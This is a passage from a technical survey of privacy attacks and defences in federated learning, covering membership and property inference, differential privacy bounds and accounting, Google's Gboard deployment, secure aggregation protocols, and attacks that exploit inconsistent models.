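When two clients trained a model to tell men from women, the attacker perfectly separated batches with sunglasses from batches without them, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data. The network's early layers had learned to respond to many visible features, whether or not the task needed them. The attack could also recognise a particular person when only half of the photographs in a batch showed that person. When a model was trained on reviews of doctors to predict only the rating, the attack still inferred the doctor's specialty almost perfectly.

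As more clients take part, each client's share of the sum the attacker sees gets smaller. On photographs, the attack worked less well once more than about a dozen clients took part, but it still identified many review authors among 30 clients. An active attacker can strengthen the signal by training its own copy of the model on both the real task and the property. Its updates then push the joint model to represent the property more clearly.

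Clients can hardly prevent all such inferences by choosing better features. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves a trade-off between how useful shared features are for a task and how well they hide everything else. The paper also replicates the attack by Melis and colleagues on shared gradients. The gradients always helped the attacker infer at least one sensitive attribute more than they helped with the task.

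### The definition and its limit on attackers

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

The output includes everything the attacker sees, which in federated learning can mean the model after every round. A small $\varepsilon$ means the presence of any one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare outcomes for which this does not hold, and designers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records.

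The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose $D'$ contains the record and $D$ does not, and let $S$ be the set of outputs for which the attacker says "member". The probability of landing in $S$ is then the TPR under $D'$ and the FPR under $D$, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

The definition also holds with the two data sets swapped. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) uses this to get a companion limit. Applied to the outputs for which the attacker says "not a member", the definition gives $1 - \mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$, or

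$$\mathrm{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \mathrm{FPR})$$

The attacker has to respect both limits, so the lower one counts. The table assumes a negligible $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attacker can do little better than guess at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the definition of differential privacy rules out almost nothing at $\varepsilon = 8$. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove that a procedure is differentially private if and only if every possible test obeys the two limits for every pair of neighbouring data sets.

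### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes one line of ordinary training. In the form that Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give, it clips each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, adds the results and then adds bell-shaped random noise to every entry:

$$\tilde g = \sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, C^2\sigma^2 I)$$

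Clipping is necessary because the noise has to hide the largest contribution any record could make, which would otherwise have no limit. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise relative to the clipping bound $C$. Batch normalisation mixes the records of a batch, so designers replace it with layer normalisation, which treats each record separately.

The alignment test shows what the noise achieves. Take the strongest possible attacker, who knows every record except $z$ and subtracts all the known gradients. Along the direction of $g_z$, the remainder is either pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ or the same noise shifted by at most $C$. The two cases lie $1/\sigma$ standard deviations apart, no matter how many weights the model has. If training uses the record $k$ times, the attacker can add up the evidence, and the gap grows to $\sqrt{k}/\sigma$. The best the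 attacker can do is

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $a$. With $\sigma = 1$ and an FPR of 1%, the attacker finds 9% of members after one use of each record and 75% after nine.

Accounting keeps track of this loss over a whole training run. The simplest rule adds up the parameters, so 1,000 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each give $\varepsilon = 10$. This is too pessimistic, because the random evidence from different rounds partly cancels. If the designer accepts a slightly larger $\delta$, with an extra amount $\delta'$, the total is at most

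$$k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}$$

which comes to about 1.8 for the same 1,000 rounds and $\delta' = 10^{-6}$. Kairouz and colleagues worked out the exact worst case, which is lower still.

Random sampling helps further, because the attacker does not know which batches contain the record. If each step includes every record with probability $q$, then $T$ steps of DP-SGD give roughly

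$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

With $q$ = 1%, 10,000 steps, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves $\varepsilon$, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it.

### Google's keyboard models

The largest documented deployment is Gboard. According to *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), Google had already trained twenty Gboard models with DP-FTRL, a method that correlates the noise of successive rounds so that part of it cancels over time. Its privacy guarantee depends on how many times a phone can contribute and how many rounds separate those contributions, not on random sampling. This suits phones because they take part when they happen to be charging, rather than when a server randomly selects them.

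Daly and colleagues compared Google's old system with its new one, which trains on encrypted uploads inside protected hardware. In the old system, a phone could contribute again after six days. When an English model was trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, a phone could contribute up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system collects 11.8 million uploads before training starts and spreads them evenly, so each is used at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The new system needs a noise multiplier of 5.16, whereas the old one would have needed 9.54 for the same privacy guarantee.

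Google states its guarantees for a whole device, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). With Gaussian noise, a zCDP of $\rho$ means that the strongest attacker can separate the cases with and without a device's data by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. A standard formula converts $\rho$ to $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. The table uses $\delta = 10^{-10}$, which is less than one divided by the world's population.

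| English model | zCDP | $\varepsilon$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from $\varepsilon$ alone | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from the noise itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In production before | 0.641 | 8.3 | 99.98% | 11.6% |
| New system | 0.215 | 4.7 | 99.1% | 4.7% |

The last two columns describe the same noise. A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is a coarse summary because it has to cover every procedure that satisfies the definition, including some that leak far more than Gaussian noise does. The lower figures are the informative ones here, and they hold even against an attacker who sees the model after every round. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 is therefore weak evidence of either safety or danger unless the designer also states what kind of noise produced it.

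In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months. Both models contained noise, so the test doesn't show the drawbacks of differential privacy compared with training without it. The models are also small, with at most 10 million weights.

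The differential privacy guarantee could become stronger without more noise. Google's operators can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so random sampling does not count toward the guarantee. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding which uploads are used, for instance by loading more than a round needs.

### When attacks find less than the limit allows

Tests against models with a large $\varepsilon$ often find little leakage. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) used a challenge from NIST, the US standards institute. Four clients trained models to predict soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants, with fewer than a hundred known candidate records for each client. The attacker was the server, which colluded with one client and could only query the models. One attack used only the loss, and the other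 combined the loss with the outputs of seven attack models.

| Guarantee | TPR at 1% FPR, loss alone | TPR at 1% FPR, combined attack | Accuracy of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.3% | 46.2% | about 93% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 200 | 0% | 30.8% | 80–85% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 10 | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

Under the definition alone, an attacker could reach over 99.99% in both rows with noise. Real attacks fall short for several reasons. The limit allows for an attacker who knows every other record and sees every step, while the attacker here saw only the finished model's answers. The limit must also hold for the most exposed record possible, whose gradient always reaches the maximum length. Finally, the accounting may overstate the privacy loss, as it does when $\varepsilon$ is the only figure given.

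A fourth reason is that the attack may be weak. Someone who tested only the loss would have concluded that $\varepsilon = 200$ stopped membership inference, but a different attack still found nearly a third of the members. A failed attack therefore sets no upper limit on the leakage. The TPR figures also come from a single client with only 13 members, so each member counts for 7.7 percentage points, and finding none of the 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The combined attack also had the advantage of learning from other records of the same client whose membership was known.

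In federated learning, every client also receives the model after each round, so attackers are closer to the worst case than these tests suggest. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks with access to all the noisy gradients came close to the formal limit.

The last column shows the effect on accuracy, measured in a separate simulation with 50 rounds, in which guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the model learned little or nothing, so there was little for it to leak. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that a designer has to choose between a model that leaks and one that fails to learn. Google's results show that this isn't true for millions of phones, though it may be for a few hundred soybeans with so many variants each.

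Noise can also reduce accuracy without providing a useful privacy guarantee. In a test by Bai and colleagues, all ten clients clipped their updates and added noise with a multiplier of at most 0.2. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points from 46%. The true-positive rate of the FedMIA-II attack dropped from 12.4% to 1.4%, but that of the SeqMIA attack rose from 10.6% to 46.8%. Over 100 rounds, a multiplier of 0.2 leaves the two cases $\sqrt{100}/0.2 = 50$ standard deviations apart, so the formal limit on attack success has no practical effect.

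Bai and colleagues propose a defence in which clients cooperate. In each round, each client trains on only some of the classes, and the clients add noise that cancels when the server averages their updates. The defence kept both attacks below 0.6% but reduced accuracy by four percentage points, and it has no formal guarantee.

### A record or a client

The definition of differential privacy does not specify how the two data sets differ. They differ by one example, such as a photograph, in record-level privacy, and by everything one client holds in client-level privacy. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) lists over 70 studies of federated learning with differential privacy, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 1,000. Some of these values apply to records and others to clients,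 so comparing them directly makes little sense.

Record-level privacy protects little that many records have in common, such as Alice's face in a client's photographs. If $k$ photographs show her, removing them all takes $k$ steps from one data set to the next, and each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Without $\delta$, the limit becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

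Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is very strict for a single record, but for a group of $k = 100$ photographs the limit becomes $k\varepsilon = 10$, which is useless. The guarantee therefore does not protect against property inference, which concerns the whole group.

Client-level privacy closes this gap, because leaving out a client also leaves out all its photographs. Melis and colleagues note that it would limit every attack they tried. It doesn't hide patterns shared by many clients, such as a new word that people in one region have started typing, but a keyboard model has to learn these patterns to be useful.

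Client-level privacy reduces a model's accuracy less when more clients take part in each round, because the noise in the average is smaller. With a noise multiplier of 5.16 and 6,500 phones in a round, the noise in each entry of the average is about 0.0008 times the maximum length of an update. With three hospitals and the same multiplier, it is 1.72 times that length in every one of perhaps millions of entries, which overwhelms the signal. When Melis and colleagues tried client-level privacy with their small groups, the joint model failed to learn. Record-level privacy is usually the only practical option for a hospital consortium. It protects individual patients, provided each contributes one record, but not a hospital's overall patient mix.

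### Who adds the noise

Suppose the sum of $n$ clients' updates needs noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. There are three places to add it.

| Who adds the noise | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Whom a client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | None | $\sigma C$ | The server, which sees exact updates |
| Each client, in full | $\sigma C$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma C$ | Nobody |
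| The clients, in shares | $\sigma C/\sqrt{n}$ | $\sigma C$ | The other clients, and whatever hides single updates |

If every client adds the full amount of noise, the privacy guarantee also holds against the server, but the excess noise makes the model less accurate. With 6,500 clients, the sum contains about 81 times as much noise as it needs. Clients can avoid this by each adding only a share of the noise, but a single share is far too small to protect an update, so they have to combine this method with secure aggregation. In Google's new system, the protected hardware adds the noise and in effect acts as a server that the phones can check.

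Shares have a weakness when clients collude. Each client knows the noise it added, so $c$ colluding clients can subtract their shares from the sum. The variance of the noise that still protects the others falls to $(n-c)/n$ of the intended value, and the zCDP rises to

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{n}{n-c}$$

The table applies this to a zCDP of 0.215, the value of Google's new model, in an imagined system that adds noise in shares.

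| Share of clients that collude | zCDP against them | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 4.7% |
| Half | 0.43 | 8.1% |
| Two thirds | 0.645 | 11.7% |
| 90% | 2.15 | 40% |
| 99% | 21.5 | nearly 100% |

The guarantee weakens slowly at first as more clients collude. Even if half of them do, the attacker still misses more than nine in ten members at this FPR. But in a consortium of three hospitals, two colluders make up two thirds of the clients. Clients that add no noise weaken the guarantee in the same way, and also reduce the protection against outsiders. A designer who expects at most $c$ dishonest clients can have each client add noise of $\sigma C/\sqrt{n-c}$ instead. The honest clients' noise is then always sufficient, though the model carries slightly more noise than necessary if all clients are honest.

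Collusion among clients matters less in the other two arrangements. If each client adds the full noise itself, nobody else can remove it. If the server adds the noise, clients don't know its value, but a colluding server can reveal the exact updates.

### Limits on reconstruction

Membership is a yes-or-no question, so a small amount of information can answer it. Reconstructing a photograph or a card number takes much more. Noise that is too weak to hide membership may therefore still prevent reconstruction, and Balle and co-authors put a number on this in 2022. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that an attacker who sees nothing guesses the target closely enough from prior knowledge. As Hayes and colleagues report the result, an attacker who sees every step of full-batch training, and knows all the other records, succeeds with a probability of at most

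$$\exp\!\left(-\max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2\sigma^2}}\right\}^2\right)$$

The term $T/2\sigma^2$ is the zCDP of $T$ steps, so we can also calculate the limit for Google's budgets. The guarantee in the last row of the table is much weaker, with $\varepsilon$ of about 25 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

| zCDP | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | One of ten options | One of a million | Random 12-digit number |
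|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.215 | 4.7% | 33% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| 0.641 | 11.6% | 60% | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 420 million |
| 4.5 | 75% | no limit | 1 in 13 | 1 in 19,000 |

In the last row, an attacker may be able to identify three quarters of the members but has almost no chance of reconstructing a random 12-digit number. If a study's participants are publicly known and only their data is secret, a designer could reasonably accept this guarantee and add much less noise.

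The result depends heavily on $\kappa$. A privacy budget that keeps long numbers safe gives little protection to a diagnosis that the attacker has already narrowed down to ten possibilities, so the designer has to estimate what attackers already know.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) instead limits how accurate a reconstruction can be. In the version that Hayes and colleagues quote, the mean squared error is at least $1/(4(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ this bound is 0.00008 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so it allows an almost perfect copy. The result also assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data, whereas real attackers know, for example, that photographs are mostly smooth.

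Hayes and colleagues tested how much noise a reconstruction attack can tolerate. Their attacker knew all the training data except one image and saw every noisy gradient. The attack began to succeed on handwritten digits at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000, and on small photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker with only the finished model failed at every reasonable setting. These thresholds apply to one attack, but they also derived a tighter limit on reconstruction than the one above and built an attack that nearly reaches it. They found that two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction. A designer concerned about reconstruction should therefore calculate that limit directly.

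### Noise against poisoning

Client-level privacy also limits what a client can do to the model. When the guarantee is strong, one client's data and messages barely change the probability of any outcome, including a backdoor in the finished model. Suppose a failure would happen in 1% of training runs without an attacker. With a zCDP of 0.215, one malicious client can raise this to at most 4.7%. The limit is 16% for two malicious clients and 83% for five, because their contributions add up while the noise stays the same.

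The formal protection therefore disappears long before an attacker controls as many phones as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Even 0.01% of 11.8 million phones is more than a thousand. The protection also requires someone other than the client to enforce the clipping, since a poisoning client will not clip its own update.

Norm clipping alone had mixed results against poisoning in experiments, as did FLAME, which combines clipping with noise. FLAME adds noise to blur malicious updates rather than to meet a chosen privacy budget, so these results don't show how well a model trained with Google's level of noise would resist poisoning.

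Poisoning can also help an attacker infer membership, as in the attack by Nasr and colleagues that raises the loss on a record. In *Find a Scapegoat*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a newer attack of this kind on hospital records. The attack was right in 89.7% of cases with plain averaging. With differential privacy, it was right in 89.0% when clients held similar data and 90.6% when they did not. The median, which protects well against some poisoning, raised these figures to 91.3% and 93.0%.

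This is consistent with the formal limit, which also covers active attackers. If half of the tested records are members and $\delta$ is negligible, no attack can have an accuracy above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$. An accuracy of 90.6% is therefore possible only if $\varepsilon$ for a record is at least 2.3. The maximum accuracy would be 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

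## Secure aggregation

A client that adds only a share of the noise needs something else to hide its update from the server. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol on which most later ones build. The protocol hides single updates well, but the sum can still reveal private data. A server that gives clients different models can also reduce the sum to one client's update.

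### Masks that cancel

Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 4. The masks are 7 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 10 for B and C.

| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + (−3) | 9 |
| B | 2 | − 7 + 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | − (−3) − 10 | −3 |

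The messages add up to 11, which is also the sum of 5, 2 and 4.

With ordinary arithmetic, an unusually large message would suggest a large value. The clients therefore calculate modulo a fixed number $R$, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. If $R$ is 100, C sends 97 instead of −3, and the total of 111 wraps around to 11. Masks drawn uniformly from 0 to 99 make every message equally likely, whatever the client's value. The method requires whole numbers, so clients first scale and round their updates.

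An update can have millions of entries, and each needs its own mask value. To avoid exchanging all these values, each client publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key. Any two clients can combine their own secret key with the other's public key to get the same short seed, which nobody else can compute. A pseudorandom generator stretches this seed into a mask as long as the update.

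### Clients that drop out

If C disconnects before sending anything, the server computes 9 + 5 = 14, although A and B's values add up to only 7. The extra 7 is −3 + 10, the sum of the two masks that C's message would have cancelled.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. The method, Shamir's secret sharing, uses the secret as the constant term of a random polynomial. If two shares should be enough to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line. For the secret 5, a client might choose the line $5 + 3x$ and hand out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and thus the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. For a threshold of $t$ shares, the polynomial has degree $t-1$. After C drops out, the server collects $t$ shares, rebuilds C's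 secret key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts 7 from 14.

But C may only have been slow. If its message of −3 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can calculate −3 + (−3) + 10 = 4, which is C's value. A dishonest server could simply pretend that the message was late. Each client therefore adds a second mask, which it makes from a seed $b_u$ of its own, and distributes shares of that seed too. Client $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

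$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{uv}) - \sum_{v < u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{uv}) \pmod R$$

where PRG is the pseudorandom generator and $s_{uv}$ the seed that $u$ and $v$ have in common. If C's second mask is 20, it sends 17, and the late message gives the server only 24.

A full round has five steps:

1. The clients send their public keys to the server, which passes them on.
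2. Each client encrypts shares of its secret key and its own seed for the others.
3. The clients send their masked updates.
4. The server lists the clients whose updates have arrived, and the clients sign the list.
5. For each client on the list, the others release shares of its own seed. For each client that dropped out, they release shares of its secret key. They never release both for the same client.

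### Who learns what

Clients that collude only with each other learn nothing about anyone else's update from the protocol, however many they are, although they still receive the new model. A server acting alone learns only the sum of at least $t$ updates, provided that $t$ is more than half the number of clients $n$. If $t$ is more than two thirds of $n$, this also holds when fewer than a third of the clients collude with the server, except that the colluders can subtract their own updates from the sum. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, up to 333 can collude and up to 333 can drop out, and the sum left after this subtraction still combines at least 334 updates.

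These limits come from the signatures in step 4. An active server could tell some clients that C has dropped out and others that it hasn't, in order to collect both kinds of share. Clients therefore release shares only after $t$ of them have signed the same list. An honest client signs one list, but each of $n_C$ colluders can sign two, so there are at most $n + n_C$ signatures. Two lists would need $2t$, which is impossible if

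$$2t > n + n_C$$

Small groups can tolerate few dropouts or colluders. Three hospitals with $t = 2$ can tolerate one dropout but no colluder. Raising $t$ to 3 lets them tolerate a colluder, but then none can drop out, and the sum hides only the other two updates.

To protect against an active server, clients also need a trusted registry of each other's signing keys. Otherwise the server could invent all the other clients in a round and collect every share of the one real client's secrets. The guarantee covers only privacy, so a client can still send false values or make the round fail.

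Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, studied two-round designs in which relays pass messages on and security does not depend on the attacker's computing power. They proved that secure aggregation is possible in any such design only if the clients certain to remain outnumber the possible colluders. Otherwise, the colluders could finish the round for several different lists of clients and compare the sums. Clients must also send more data as the number of possible colluders approaches this limit. If at least two relays with five clients each remain, a client's second message is half as long as its update when nobody colludes, but two and a half times as long when eight clients may collude.

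### What the masks cost

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when there are 1,024 clients and updates have about a million 16-bit entries. The factor is 1.98 for 16,384 clients and 16.8 million entries. Little of the extra data consists of keys and shares. The sum of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each can take up 26 bits, so clients have to send 26 bits per entry, which alone increases the data transferred by a factor of 1.63.

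Computation is a bigger problem when clients drop out. The table shows the server's time for one round with updates of only 100,000 entries.

| Clients that drop out | 500 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10% | 62 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 30% | 143 seconds | 414 seconds |

When a client drops out, the server has to regenerate one mask for every client that remains. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, it regenerates 90,000 masks, compared with 1,000 if all stay. The work also grows in proportion to the length of the update, so a keyboard model with 10 million weights would take about a hundred times as long on the same single-threaded program. Each client needed less than two seconds.

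Later protocols reduce this work. In a 2020 design by Bell and co-authors, each client exchanges masks with only a few neighbours. LightSecAgg lets the server recover the combined mask of the remaining clients in one step, instead of rebuilding the masks of each missing client. Flamingo, from 2023, reuses one key setup over many rounds.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) compared the original protocol with versions of the neighbour design. Simulated hospitals trained a network with 60,034 weights to tell normal from abnormal recordings of brain activity. The table gives totals for 100 rounds with 70 clients.

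| Protocol | Time for aggregation | Computation per client | Protocol traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 814 s | 25.2 s | 2.15 GB |
| Neighbours only | 49 s | 1.9 s | 1.77 GB |
| Neighbours, with checks on the server | 76 s | 3.6 s | 2.00 GB |
| The same, with a notary | 202 s | 5.9 s | 3.72 GB |

The checks in the third row stop the server from showing different clients different keys or lists. The server must commit to a single list of public keys, and clients release their shares only after enough neighbours have confirmed in writing who is taking part. In the scheme in the last row, a notary receives a few weighted sums of each client's entries and uses them to test the server's total. The weights are public in advance, so a dishonest server could choose a false total that passes. The notary also relies on the server for the list of participants.

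Having few neighbours weakens the protection against collusion. With 70 clients, each had 11 neighbours, and six shares were enough to rebuild a client's secrets. If a third of all clients colluded with the server, a given client would have at least six colluding neighbours in about one round in ten. Over 100 rounds with new neighbours each time, almost every client would be exposed at least once. More neighbours would make this rarer but add overhead.

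Rajabi and Toorani simulated no dropouts or attacks, and ran the 70-client test only once. The whole run took 27,920 seconds with the neighbour design and 18,014 without protection, but the measured aggregation time accounts for little of that difference. They kept no accuracy figures for unprotected training. With 40 clients, accuracy was 77.7% with a notary and 70.4% without one. The notary doesn't change the model, so this difference must come from how the recordings were divided. The study therefore shows that training works under secure aggregation, but not whether secure aggregation reduces accuracy.

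### Taking sums apart

In an early test, *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that membership inference on single updates had a precision of about 61–70% without masks and 50% with them. This is expected, since a masked update looks like random numbers. The result does not apply to the sum, which the server sees without masks.

Sums over changing groups can give single values away. Suppose the values of A, B and C stay the same for three rounds and a different client is missing each time. The server sees A + B = 7, A + C = 9 and B + C = 6. No sum covers fewer than two clients, but together they have only one solution, 5, 2 and 4. In general, the sums $S$ are the product of a table $P$ of zeros and ones, which records who took part in which round, and the updates $G$:

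$$S = P\,G$$

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server knows $P$, so it needs only as many independent sums as there are clients. Lam and co-authors showed in 2021 that a server can succeed even if it must infer $P$ from side information about how clients took part.

Real updates change from round to round because the model changes and clients draw new batches. To prevent this, the attack by Lam and co-authors requires the server to send the same model every time and the clients to reuse the same data. The attack is a threat to a fixed group of hospitals, but little threat to phones that take part in only a few rounds out of thousands.

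A client's traits are more stable than its updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) exploits this by computing a score for a property from each sum of updates and then solving for each client's score. The server can do this while following the protocol.

Membership inference doesn't even require taking the sum apart, because the alignment test also works on sums. If $n$ clients contribute $B$ records each and the gradients are unrelated, the record's own term stands out by a factor of

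$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{nB}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With 11 million weights and 100 records per client, it falls from 330 for one client to 33 for a sum over 100 clients and 4 for a sum over 6,500, so adding more clients weakens the signal only slowly. Ngo and co-authors called a 2024 paper, which *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* cites, *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a similar test for medical summaries that several institutions compute together. An attacker checks how closely the combined summary fits a donor's data, since it tends to fit the donors behind it better than other people.

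Some reconstruction attacks also work despite secure aggregation. In FedSGD, if the model processes each image separately, the sum of gradients from eight clients with 16 images each equals the gradient of one batch of 128 images, up to a scale factor. Results for large batches therefore also apply to summed gradients, as the table shows for attacks on small fully connected networks.

| Attack | Records in the sum | For example | Share recovered |
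|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling by a passive server, ImageNet | 128 | 8 clients with 16 each | 94.7% |
| Peeling by a passive server, ImageNet | 256 | 16 clients with 16 each | 17.5% |
| Peeling with an altered first layer, ImageNet | 300 | 30 clients with 10 each | 98% |
| Verifiable attack over 12 rounds, census data | 2,048 | 128 clients with 16 each | 100% |

The last attack needs the same clients and data in every round. In all four cases the server gets the records but does not learn which client holds each one. This gives some protection if the records are photographs of streets, but very little if they are photographs of faces, which can identify people on their own.

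### Different models for different clients

An active server can get around the masks however many clients take part, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the normal model to its target and an altered one to every other client. In the altered model, the inputs to one ReLU layer are always negative, so its neurons are never active and no gradient passes back through it. The clients that receive this model therefore report zeros for that layer and all the layers before it. If C is the target, the server receives the masked versions of 0, 0 and 4, and the masks cancel to leave 4, which is C's value.

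The server can then apply gradient inversion to C's update as if there were no secure aggregation. The attack takes one round per target. The target sees nothing unusual, but the other clients could easily notice that their gradients are zero and refuse to continue, leaving the server with too few shares to finish the round.

A second version of the attack is much harder to notice because it suppresses only two of the model's weights. The server trains the target's copy so that these two weights receive a gradient only if the batch contains a particular image. In all other copies their gradient is always zero, so a non-zero entry in the sum indicates that the target has the image. On three sets of small photographs, the attack never missed the image. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of batches without the image. Accuracy stayed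 above 96% in every set-up. Many of the false alarms came from similar pictures, which may also interest an attacker.

Pasquini and colleagues propose two remedies. Clients can sign a fingerprint of the model they received and compare it with the others', which may take an extra round of messages. Or, without extra messages, they can derive each mask from both the common seed and the model. Two clients with the same model still get the same mask, but if A and B have different models, A might add 7 while B subtracts 52. The masks no longer cancel, and the server is left with a meaningless number. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that all clients have the same model.

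Neither remedy stops a server that sends every client the same altered model, as in the third and fourth rows of the table above. Both depend on a trusted registry of keys, and neither suits asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design.

### Noise in shares

Masks don't limit what the sum of the updates reveals, so each client also adds a share of the noise needed to protect the sum. If the sum of 100 updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only 1, and the masks protect the individual updates.

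The noise must be whole numbers, like everything else in the protocol. Some of the schemes that Wei and colleagues list use a discrete version of the bell curve, and others use Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts. Sums of Skellam noise also follow a Skellam distribution, which makes the total easy to analyse.

Clients that drop out take their noise with them. If the sum needs noise of $\sigma C$ and the protocol guarantees at least $t$ updates, of which $n_C$ may come from colluders, each client should add

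$$\frac{\sigma C}{\sqrt{t - n_C}}$$

With 1,000 clients, a threshold of 667 and up to 333 colluders, the sum carries 1.73 times as much noise as necessary when every client is honest and stays to the end. If every client added the full amount of noise, the factor would be about 32.

This arrangement also limits the damage from inconsistent models. If the server suppresses all updates but one, the other honest clients still add their shares of noise, so the formal guarantee holds. But the server now knows whose update the noise obscures, which makes property inference more harmful, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. If the server adds the noise instead, it can omit the noise altogether.

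Wei and colleagues propose DDP-SA, a combined method that replaces pairwise masks with several intermediate servers. Each client clips its gradients, adds noise and splits the result into three random numbers that add up to it. The client sends one number to each of three servers, which add up what they receive and pass their totals to the main server. An attacker who controls two of the three learns nothing about any individual update, but if one server fails, nobody can compute the sum.

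They tested the method on a three-parameter model that had to learn the formula $y = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ from 10,000 artificial examples. R² measures how well the predictions fit, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | R² | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.9999 | 112 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.9999 | 138 minutes |
| Noise only | 0.9357 | 172 minutes |
| DDP-SA (both) | 0.9666 | 203 minutes |

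Wei and colleagues conclude that DDP-SA is more accurate than noise alone. But both methods add the same noise, and splitting a number and putting it back together doesn't change its value. Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be due to chance or to the software.

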